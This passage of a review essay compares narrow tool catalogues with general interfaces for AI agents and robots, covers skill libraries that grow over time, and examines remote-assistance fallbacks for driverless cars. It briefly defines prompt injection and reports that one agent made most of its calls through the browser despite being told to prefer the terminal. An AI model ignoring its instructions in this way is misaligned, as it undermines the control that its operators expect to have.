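Giving an agent both interfaces closed little of the apparent gap. With Sonnet 4.6, the combined agent completed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, slightly fewer than with either the terminal or the browser alone, at almost four times the terminal's cost. With Opus 4.6, it completed 83.0%, compared with 79.1% for the terminal. Sonnet made 82% of its calls through the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for working with data. On tasks that required filtering a list, it used 30 to 50 calls to click through menus when a few requests would have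 been enough.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared tool catalogues with command lines on one software task. Only six of 21 runs used the attached catalogue's tools exclusively. A designer who adds a general interface as a fallback therefore can't assume that the agent will save it for tasks the narrow tools cannot handle. If the narrow tools are supposed to make ordinary work safer, something outside the model has to control when the general interface is available.

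In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, in which websites offer an interface built for agents. It might allow more than today's APIs but deliberately less than a person can do in a browser. They offer design principles but no prototype. Under this proposal, the primitives would be chosen by service operators, who know better than agent developers what their services can do. Someone would still have to decide which rare tasks deserve an operation.

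### The same functions in a different form

Success rates can also differ between interfaces that allow the same actions. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same set of actions as either named tools or typed commands, both of which called the same underlying code. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the tools and 56.7 with the commands. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did slightly better with the tools, scoring 64.4 against 59.5.

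A 36.6-point difference arose without any difference in coverage, and it is nearly as large as the 40-point gain from the general request tool. That gain alone therefore cannot show that the catalogues lacked anything. The evidence that they did is the list of missing operations and fields.

Merging tools can hurt performance even when no functions are removed. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) compared the same functions packaged as eight to ten single-purpose tools, four broader tools, two tools, or one all-in-one tool. In one smart-home task, the agent had to lock the doors, start the cameras and set an alarm rule. This took eight calls with the single-purpose tools, three with the four broader tools, and five with the all-in-one tool, which required the agent to specify the operation in each call.

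On a set of 81 tasks, nine small models completed 16.4% more tasks with the four-tool version than with the single-purpose tools, and 33.6% more than with the all-in-one tool. In 28.2% of runs with the all-in-one tool, the model answered without calling it.

This seems to contradict Bechard and colleagues' result, in which a single tool did far better than a catalogue of 83. The results differ partly because their request tool could do things that the catalogue could not, whereas the all-in-one tool only rearranged existing functions. The models also differed greatly. The largest that Paschalides and colleagues tested has 20.9 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware. A general primitive is also easier for a model to use when its form is familiar from training, and the training data probably included many GitLab requests but no calls to an invented smart-home tool.

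Newer models also gain more from general interfaces. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, had 14 models call the same functions either one at a time in a fixed format or by writing a short program. Eleven did at least as well with programs. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs, mainly because they wrote the code for a line break into their scripts instead of an actual line break. This fault was unrelated to the tasks and disappeared in later models. A designer who tested programs with one of those three models would have rejected an interface that suits most models released since.

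### Vercel's cut from 17 tools to two

Some companies have moved from narrow tools to general ones in their own products. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, built an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes how the first version grew to 17 tools, including ones for searching the data catalogue, planning a query and checking its syntax. According to the post, "every edge case meant another patch", and the engineers spent more time maintaining the tools than improving the agent.

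The new agent had two tools instead of the old agent's 17. One runs any command in an isolated environment that contains the files describing the company's data, and the other runs a database query. The old agent succeeded on four of five test questions, and the new one succeeded on all five. Average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds, and the model processed 37% less text.

The success rates are very weak evidence, because an agent that still answered 80% of questions correctly would get five out of five about a third of the time. The savings in time are larger, but they also come from only five questions, and one very slow failure accounts for much of the old agent's average time.

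The change also did little to extend what the agent could do to the database, since the query tool was one of the original 17 and the new version kept it. The agent now learned what the data meant by reading the files itself instead of using specialised search tools. Vercel's engineers add that this worked only because those files were already clear and consistent. The case is better evidence about the effort of maintaining many narrow tools than about coverage. The engineers' complaint about patches matches the pressure one would expect from the argument from rare tasks.

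### A narrower tool that did better than a shell

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) later found the opposite. Goyal, who works at the evaluation-software company Braintrust, ran the test with Vercel's help. It compared three agents on questions about a collection of software bug reports and proposed fixes, such as how many open reports mention security. One agent could only query a database in SQL, the standard database language. Another had a shell, which runs general commands on files, and the third could only search and read files.

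| Agent | Correct answers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

The shell agent wrote elaborate chains of commands, but these did not lead to better answers. Part of SQL's original 47-point lead came from faults in the test. Some commands ran out of time because the shell software was slow at handling 68,000 files. Five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and in some cases the shell agent had found valid results that the answer key left out. The lead narrowed considerably after engineers fixed these faults.

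SQL is narrower than a shell because it reaches only the database, but it is very general within it. A single query can filter, count and combine any of the records, even to answer questions nobody anticipated. SQL is a vocabulary in the sense that Qin and colleagues use for robots, whereas the ServiceNow catalogue was mostly a menu. A designer can therefore restrict what a primitive touches and still let the agent combine operations freely within that limit. This works best when all the tasks concern one kind of data, as they did in this test.

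Goyal then gave one agent both SQL and the shell. It answered with a query and checked the result by searching the files. This agent was consistently right, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes. The check roughly doubled the text the model processed. The shell helped mainly by letting the agent verify answers, which requires only read access.

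## Whether libraries that grow close the gap

Most of the libraries in these experiments did not change from one task to the next. In practice, engineers add entries as tasks fail, and agents increasingly add entries themselves. A library may stop growing because it covers nearly everything its users ask for, or because its users or testers have stopped bringing new kinds of task. Counting entries doesn't show which is true, so the best evidence is the success rate on kinds of task that were not used to build the library.

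Few studies measure whether growing libraries close the gap. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026, and found that benchmarks often report only final performance and not how the library changed.

### Writing a skill when none fits

*Uni-Skill* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that starts with basic skills for grasping and placing. A vision-language model checks whether these are enough for the task. If not, it describes the missing skill, such as folding a cloth, and the system looks for similar movements among more than 10,000 labelled clips from 350 hours of robot video. Using the matching clips as examples, GPT-4o marks a contact point and a series of waypoints on the camera image, and the system uses depth data to convert these marks into positions in space.

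On ten simulated tasks outside the basic skills, Uni-Skill succeeded in 41% of trials. Code as Policies, limited to the same basic skills, succeeded in 1%, and a method in which GPT-4o marks points without retrieved examples succeeded in 10%. On eight tasks that the basic skills covered, Uni-Skill succeeded in 42%. Lacking a ready-made skill therefore no longer seemed to hurt Uni-Skill's success rate much, although both rates are low and the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

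The skills have narrow names, but each new one is the same general primitive, which makes contact at a chosen point and then moves the hand through a series of waypoints. The retrieved clips help the model choose the path. The primitive has a fixed limit, because the waypoints specify position and orientation but not force. A "loosen lid" skill made this way could turn the hand in the right direction but could not specify a torque of five newton-metres.

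### Saving programs that worked

Agents can also save parts of their own successful programs. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, is an early example. To build CaP-Agent0's library, Fu and colleagues pooled the successful programs that 12 models had written with low-level primitives for seven robot tasks. They extracted the functions and used Gemini 3 Pro to find logic that recurred across tasks. A single pass produced nine functions.

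Each of these functions combines calls that the agent could already make, so the library does not expand what the robot can do in principle. It saves the agent from rewriting the same error-prone code, which helps when a task takes too many calls or the agent fails to find the right combination. CaP-Agent0 also keeps its low-level primitives, so the agent can still attempt tasks that the nine functions do not fit.

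### Motion codes and whole policies as entries

Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani (2026), in *ROBOCODE*, learned a library of 32 "codes" from recorded robot motion, which they cut into chunks of 16 steps with seven numbers each. A neural network learned to represent each chunk as a blend of the codes, giving every code a weight between 0 and 1. They then froze the codes and trained a small network for each task to choose the blend. On five simulated tasks, this approach succeeded 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 68.8% for a standard method that predicts the motion directly. Most of the lead came from one task, standing a peg upright.

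Although the list of codes is finite, the weights vary continuously, so the policy can produce infinitely many motions. This makes the library closer to a compressed form of raw control than to a fixed list of motions. But a chunk contains 112 numbers and the blend has only 32 weights, so the policy cannot produce most conceivable chunks. Peng and colleagues learned the codes from the same five tasks they used for testing, which leaves open whether rare tasks need the excluded motions.

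*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts an entire VLA into a small library. Six ordinary primitives move the hand, rotate the wrist and work the gripper. The seventh passes a text prompt to the VLA, which controls the arm in short bursts until a stopping condition is met. The language model planning the task uses the seventh primitive for grasping, turning taps and other contact tasks. It calls this primitive like any other, but the primitive is general, and nobody can list the motions it might produce. With Claude Code as the planner, the combination succeeded in 82.4% of LIBERO-PRO trials, compared with 50.0% for the same VLA alone.

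Zhang and colleagues deliberately add no further primitives to the library and instead let the planner learn when each existing one works. The planner practises each task on one example and stores the sequence of calls that succeeded. On one group of tasks with swapped objects, success was 87% with this memory and 31% without it. A stored sequence works much like a narrow primitive for that task, so the library still grows in practice.

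Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PrimitiveVLA*, show how much a fixed list can gain from broader entries. They trained VLAs to perform 11 motions, such as "pull" and "twist", on whatever object a coloured mask marks in the image, so the same "pull" can work on both a cabinet and a microwave. This method raised the success rate of the VLA π0.5 on long tasks from 30.5% to 80.25%.

### Growth that levels off

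Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agent save scripts and notes in a folder that it kept from one office task to the next. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, went through each platform's tasks once and created 38 skill files.

| Platform | Skill files | Gain in success | Cost per task without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 11 | 3.4 points | $0.78 | $0.44 |
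| GitLab | 2 | 1.6 points | $0.28 | $0.31 |
| ERPNext | 25 | 5.3 points | $0.46 | $0.35 |

The procedure in a file is typically a single API call, and most of the text describes pitfalls, such as an ERPNext setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. The agent wrote little about GitLab, probably because the model already knew its API well. The 1.6-point gain on GitLab is smaller than the variation Bechard and colleagues measured between repeated runs on GitLab with another model.

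On ServiceNow and ERPNext, the folder grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. This may not show that a few dozen skills cover most office work, because the 330 ServiceNow tasks come from only 33 types, with ten versions of each. If the order mixed the types evenly, the chance that a given type had not appeared in the first third would be about (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, so the agent would have met nearly all 33 types by then and had little new to write about. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.2, by contrast, the number of types met would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between the 110th task and the 330th.

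Other libraries also seem to stop growing at a size that reflects the test. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) started with the same five skills on two benchmarks. It ended with 41 on the smaller benchmark and 235 on the larger one, which spans eight academic fields. In *SkillFlow* (2026), an agent created about 63 skills but kept about 11 after repeated pruning, and these covered all seven of the test's task categories.

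A library's growth also depends on its rule for adding skills. In one training run in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the library reached 135 skills in 40 steps, then added 77 more over the next 120 steps to reach 212. Growth slowed because new skills came only from failures, and the agent could already solve most of its training tasks, so it had fewer failures to learn from. This slowdown fits a library whose gap is closing, but only for the tasks in training.

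A larger library can also be a sign of a weaker model. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared the libraries that two models built over a series of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly small library and used it often, while GPT-4o accumulated more skills, each closely tied to one task, and used them less. An engineer who saw only GPT-4o's library might conclude that the tasks had little in common.

### Tests on new kinds of task

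*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) shows that a flattening performance curve can be misleading. Its agent works in programs such as Excel and the audio editor Reaper, using skills distilled from human-made material. In every program, performance rose with library size but flattened near 200 skills. Going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 percentage points, so a designer might reasonably have stopped adding skills.

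On a separate set of novel tasks, however, a fixed library of 891 skills gave an average score of only 41.2%. Letting the system create up to 100 more skills on demand raised the score to 62.8%. The earlier curve had flattened because the library could add little more on those tasks, but novel tasks still needed skills it lacked. The system did not add the new skills to its permanent library, so the result does not show whether the next batch of novel tasks would have needed fewer new skills.

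The clearest evidence of a shrinking gap comes from robots. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent debug robot programs in simulation and save the repairs that worked. In one case, a robot could see a radio on a table but could not drive up to it, because the route planner rejected each target position as too close to the table's edge. The agent wrote a routine that tries other angles of approach and saved it as a skill for similar failures. A repair enters the library only after a second agent reproduces its success.

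Lu and colleagues then tested libraries built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 practice tasks on longer tasks that the agent had not seen. The agent wrote one program for each task, with no debugging. Success rose consistently with library size and averaged 31% with the largest library, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. Larger libraries therefore narrowed the gap, but even with the largest, more than two thirds of attempts failed, and four sizes are too few to show how much further growth would help.

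A robot can also practise before anyone gives it a task. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), an agent set its own tasks in simulation and saved what it learned. After 50 rounds of play, its library raised success on a real robot by 8.8 points over CaP-Agent0. Skills learned this way are ready before a task fails, but they help with a stuck jar only if the robot happens to have practised something similar.

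Broad primitives also leave a gap. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on household tasks in a simulated kitchen. It succeeded 80% to 92% of the time on familiar single-skill tasks, depending on the planner. On unseen tasks that combine several skills, it succeeded 13.8% to 15.0% of the time, even though the planner had practised each task once. The VLA alone succeeded 5.0% of the time on these tasks, so adding a general primitive about tripled the success rate.

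### The same primitives with a better model

Some of this gap closes without any new primitives. Lu and colleagues ran the same system with different language models on ten tasks in which objects had changed places. Every model had the same robot functions and started with an empty skill library. The success rate was 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. The functions were sufficient for nearly all the tasks, but the older model often failed to find the right way to use them.

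Two harder tasks show what the newer models did differently. One was to put a book under a shelf, in a space too low for a hand holding the book upright. The other was to push a plate to a stove with a bowl and a box in the way.

| Model | Book under shelf | Plate to stove |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 84% |

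Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf. GPT-6 Astra lifted the plate over the clutter instead of pushing it. The existing library was enough to solve both tasks, though an engineer who had seen only Opus 4.6's results could easily have concluded that each needed a new primitive.

People had already shown that this kind of robot could put the book under the shelf and push the plate when nothing was in the way. Such a benchmark can reveal poor use of a library but is unlikely to include tasks that the robot's functions cannot express. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that if a task needs sensing or control that the functions do not offer, the agent has to approximate it inefficiently or wait for people to extend the functions.

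### Who holds the lower-level access

New skills usually come from a layer beneath the library. CaP-Agent0's functions came from programs with low-level access, the ServiceNow notes came from an agent with a terminal, and Peng and colleagues' codes came from recorded motor commands. So while a library grows, someone or something must have the access that the library is supposed to block, whether that is an engineer, a person steering the robot, an agent in a simulator or the deployed system itself.

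One option is to confine that access to a simulator. Lu and colleagues took three skills that their agent had discovered in simulation and gave them to another agent programming a real two-armed robot of a different type. Success at lifting a can rose from 13 of 20 trials to 19, and success with a drawer rose from 0 to 11. The second agent also processed far less text before its programs worked. But it used the skills as advice rather than as finished primitives. It still had to write and debug programs on the real robot, so it needed lower-level access there too.

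A deployed system that learns for itself keeps that access in the real world. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra solve a Rubik's Cube with two robot arms, saving what it learned as text. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes and the next two succeeded. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 3. This probably overstates the learning, because the average includes time spent inspecting the cube, which was spread over only three turns in the first attempt but 25 in the last. A person also gave initial guidance and reset the scene between attempts.

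Bechard and colleagues' agent also kept its terminal throughout, so the gains of 1.6 to 5.3 points measure the benefit of notes to an agent that could already send any request. What the 38 skills would cover as a fixed catalogue can't be inferred from these gains. A direct test would let the library grow, take away the terminal and then measure success on new kinds of task.

Growth also makes reviewing a library in advance less useful. In Lu and colleagues' system, the second agent checks each skill only when it enters the library, and Lu and colleagues warn that old entries may become redundant or misleading. An engineer who wants the assurance of a fixed library would have to freeze it after each round of growth and review the new entries, including how they combine with the old ones.

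### What a larger catalogue costs

A long list of narrow skills helps only if the agent picks the right skill. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

Errors on this scale could outweigh any gain in coverage. If task frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, 20 primitives would cover about 51% of demand and 200 would cover 69%. If choices from the smaller library were correct 90% of the time and choices from the larger one 20% of the time, the smaller library would complete about 46% of requests and the larger one 14%. Each narrow primitive would then make the others harder to find, which strengthens the argument for replacing many of them with one general primitive.

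But both models are old, and a later test found a different pattern. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents the one skill they needed along with 0, 9, 19 or 29 unrelated ones. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and then changed little up to 30. Most failures in the larger libraries came from agents calling no skill rather than the wrong one. Better prompts might fix this, whereas confusion between similar skills would require clearer descriptions or fewer entries. The test stopped at 30 skills, so it cannot show whether newer models perform well with 200.

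Instead of showing the whole list, designers can have the system search for a few relevant skills first. Li's survey found that searching one undivided list can also become less reliable as the library grows, which is a reason to group skills or remove rarely used ones. But removing skills by how often they are used would tend to remove those for rare tasks first.

### A forecast that failed within months

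Benjie Holson, the roboticist who wrote the hard list of humanoid tasks mentioned earlier, tried to identify household tasks that existing robots could not do. He told Scientific American that he had assumed robots with cameras, simple grippers and limited precision, but no sense of touch. He then chose 15 challenges meant to force designers beyond those limits, and expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them in about three months, without adding touch sensors.

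A camera on the robot's wrist can replace the force sensors that Holson had thought necessary, because it shows how the rubber on the fingers and the object they hold bend under pressure. As with the book under the shelf, the task was possible with the available equipment, but nobody had yet found out how to do it. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a gap is structural. Stronger evidence would be a limit that rules out every solution. Even the three newton-metre cap on the kitchen robot's "turn" is not such a limit, because the robot might still succeed by using hot water.

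Physical Intelligence trained its models on demonstrations and did not use a skill library, so the forecast does not show that a longer list of narrow skills would have been enough. Holson also warned that a robot that has completed a task once might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He still cut his estimate of the time until home robots arrive, from at least 15 years to at least six.

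## Fallbacks chosen in deployed products and driverless cars

A company with paying users has to decide what its system does today when nothing in the library fits a task, even if the gap might close in a few years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by giving its software agents a mouse and keyboard. Companies that run driverless cars mostly have the car stop or ask a person for advice, and several have deliberately given that person no way to drive it.

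### From special tools to the mouse and keyboard

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company made the change in 2024. Until then, developers had built special environments and tools for each kind of task, which Anthropic described as making the tools fit the model. A model that reads screenshots, moves a cursor and types could instead use almost any program people already use. This is a commercial application of the claim that building one general primitive takes less work than building a long series of narrow ones.

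The new interface needed little training for each program. Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it learned to use others. But the model was unreliable. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, about twice the score of the next-best model of its type but far below the 70% to 75% that people usually achieve. It could not drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. During one demonstration, it accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage.

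Anthropic thus accepted failure at about six tasks in seven so that the model could attempt a wider range of tasks. It also argued that releasing the feature early was safer, because it would be better to find the problems of mouse-and-keyboard control before the arrival of later models that might pose much more serious risks. The main problem it named was prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an image contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user.

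The feature became generally available in August 2026. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API, so no catalogue of API tools can cover them. The customer reports that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13 with the new version, and that every task finished. This testimonial comes from a product announcement and doesn't give the number of runs, so it is weak evidence of reliability. It is better evidence that some buyers need an interface that doesn't depend on APIs.

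On the same day, Anthropic released an interface for managing skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and templates that the model loads when a task requires them. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads an insurance claim, follows a skill describing the team's filing procedure, and fills in the insurer's web form using a browser.

General access and a library therefore coexist in one product, but the library has a different purpose from the kitchen robot's. A skill describes how to file a claim but doesn't prevent the agent from clicking anything else on the page. Someone who reads every skill will know the agent's intended tasks but learn very little about what else it could do. The library still saves the company time and reduces repeated mistakes, but the company has to find its safety assurance elsewhere.

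### Additions above and below the raw interface

Even mouse and keyboard control is given to the model as a list of primitives. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 of them, including taking a screenshot, several kinds of click, typing and scrolling. One drags the cursor from one point to another with the left button down. Two more press and release the left button separately, for drags that the single drag action "can't express". With these, an agent can trace a curve in a drawing program by pressing the button, moving the cursor through several points and releasing it.

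This is a small, completed example of the pressure towards lower-level control. The ready-made drag action could not perform every kind of drag, so the developers added its parts as separate actions. The list still does not cover everything a hand can do with a mouse. For example, no action holds down the middle button while the cursor moves, which is how some 3D-modelling programs rotate the view. These programs usually offer another way to rotate it, so the gap may not matter much.

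Anthropic also added a higher-level browser tool, which reads the structure of a web page and acts on a named field or button, whereas the original tool clicks at a position on the screen. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends the browser tool for tasks that stay within web pages, and notes that the model typically uses a shell and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. A product can therefore start with raw control to gain coverage and then add narrower tools to make common tasks more reliable. The argument from rare tasks describes only the opposite order, in which a product starts with narrow tools and adds raw control later.

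Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives a figure for how often agents leave the narrower tools for the broader ones, which would show how much the raw interface matters. In the coding logs discussed earlier, one general command tool made up at least half of calls on two sets of tasks. This suggests that agents use a broad tool heavily when they have one, but the logs don't show whether a narrower tool would have worked.

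Faster use of the raw interface also leaves less time for supervision. The new version can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. A group of actions may complete an entire procedure before the model's next turn, so Anthropic warns developers who want human approval for important actions to request it before each one.

### Remote advice and remote driving

A driverless car's software already commands the steering and brakes, so the car can physically make almost any manoeuvre a human driver could, but it may lack the right judgement in a strange situation. When a person helps the car remotely, its designers again have to choose between giving that person narrow primitives and raw control.

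In remote driving, a person outside the car steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or a suggestion, and the car's software decides whether and how to act on it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which they used. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Other companies sent their own letters.

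| Company | Help a remote person can give | Direct movement of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | A tool for moving a stopped car a short distance at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, unlock doors, reboot systems | Temporary driving at up to 10 mph |

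In an example from Waymo's letter, a remote agent suggested a path, but the car had spotted an approaching cyclist and waited until the road was clear before following it. The suggestion worked like a call to a primitive. The agent chose the call and its settings, and prewritten software carried it out subject to its own checks.

Delay is one reason to avoid remote driving. Waymo reports a typical delay of about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and its US staff. A remote driver would therefore see the road 150 milliseconds late, and their commands would take another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. In those 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 8 metres at 60 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to the delay. Tesla's speed limit makes the delay far less dangerous, and its remote staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

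Security is another reason to leave out direct remote control. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who gained access to the remote-assistance system could not use it to drive them. The trucks must also stay safe if nobody answers a request for assistance, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Tesla allows direct control so that, when all other remote measures have failed, a remote driver can move a car stuck in a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a similar but narrower problem, a car stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move forward at one of several fixed steering angles until it is on the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

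Waymo and Tesla faced nearly the same rare task, but Waymo added a narrow primitive and Tesla added limited raw control. Tesla's version can move a car out of a wider range of awkward positions, while Waymo's is easier to test because it allows so few movements. Public data do not show which frees more stuck cars.

Leaving the final decision to the car also does not guarantee that it rejects bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show an obstacle there. But when it asks a question because it is uncertain about the scene, it may have no good basis for rejecting the answer.

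### Why the number of requests is unknown

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

Its staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate must be lower under this assumption, but the figures are consistent with both one answer every ten miles and one every thousand.

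Waymo's cars may also request more context even when they could confidently proceed, so the company can reasonably argue that the raw number of requests would exaggerate how much its cars depend on people. The number of situations in which a car could not continue safely without an answer would be more useful, but Waymo has not published that either.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so their library in effect already contained the right response. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, under a cautious rule from Waymo's early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages,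 but this time the requests arrived together and formed a backlog.

The Voice of San Francisco reported testimony that the cars coped well at first, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system towards evening. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure may count some cars more than once, since it is about half the fleet Waymo reported across six cities two months later. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

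A calculation shows how a fallback that works every day can fail in this way. Suppose each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each make one request an hour, they send 50 a minute and hardly wait. Now suppose a power cut makes 1,000 cars in one city request confirmation after every two minutes of driving, and there are no other requests. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send only 140 requests a minute. At that point, 280 cars are moving and 720 are stopped, each for about five minutes.

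Avoiding the queue would take about 200 agents, nearly three times as many. Engineers could instead change the software so that each car drives for eight minutes between requests, which would let the original 70 agents keep up. Waymo announced a software change of this kind, which gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's product director also told the city that the company could add remote staff as demand rose.

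Planning for average demand is a mistake because requests are not independent. Dark traffic signals are rare per mile over a year, but when they occur, hundreds of cars meet them in the same hour. A human fallback needs enough staff for that worst hour, which is much harder than staffing for many rare, unrelated tasks. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, some stalled cars also blocked others. Freeing one car could therefore require moving another first, which is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

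Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A better driving model would not by itself have provided enough people to answer the cars' requests, but it could have reduced the need for them, which was largely the aim of Waymo's update.

If moving one car took five minutes, ten remote drivers could have moved 63 cars in about half an hour. But *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile networks, and remote driving needs a better connection than remote advice does. Both become less dependable in a disaster. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, and this response would matter most after an earthquake.

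### Cars that entered closed freeways

In November 2026, the problem was that cars kept going, whereas during the power cut they had stopped too often. Potter describes two incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

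California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and continued its service on ordinary streets. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the events in closed lanes.

A fallback can begin only after the system recognises that it needs one. Potter does not report whether any of these cars requested help before entering the closure, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognise the problem or received bad advice. Waymo's remote agents cannot be relied on to catch such a mistake themselves, because they respond when a car contacts them and do not continuously monitor the cars.

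Road works are not a very rare task. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of construction zones, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed zones. It later resumed service, and the problem returned. In a comparable case, federal investigators are examining Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of those incidents happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

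These failed repairs suggest that a familiar label such as "construction zone" can cover many different situations. Cones, signs, lights and workers appear in different arrangements, so fixing the reported cases may leave others uncovered. The failures also show that about six months of attention from a well-funded company may not be enough to close a known gap. They do not show that the gap is structural, since human drivers usually manage these zones with the same controls.

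After the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. When Waymo announced them, it had not finished the remedy for closed freeway lanes, but it had already updated how its cars respond to police directing traffic. That update came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's instructions but then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked.

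Stopping the freeway service is also a fallback, one that a company and a regulator apply to a whole class of tasks. It resembles removing a primitive until engineers can show that it is safe. A taxi company can do this because it knows where the freeways are and can plan routes that avoid them. The maker of a kitchen robot could similarly refuse every task involving a gas flame, but it would find it much harder to recognise every dangerous jar.

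### Crash rates alongside these failures

Waymo has failed on rare tasks, but it has a very good crash record. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, puts the difference at 841 injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

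An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

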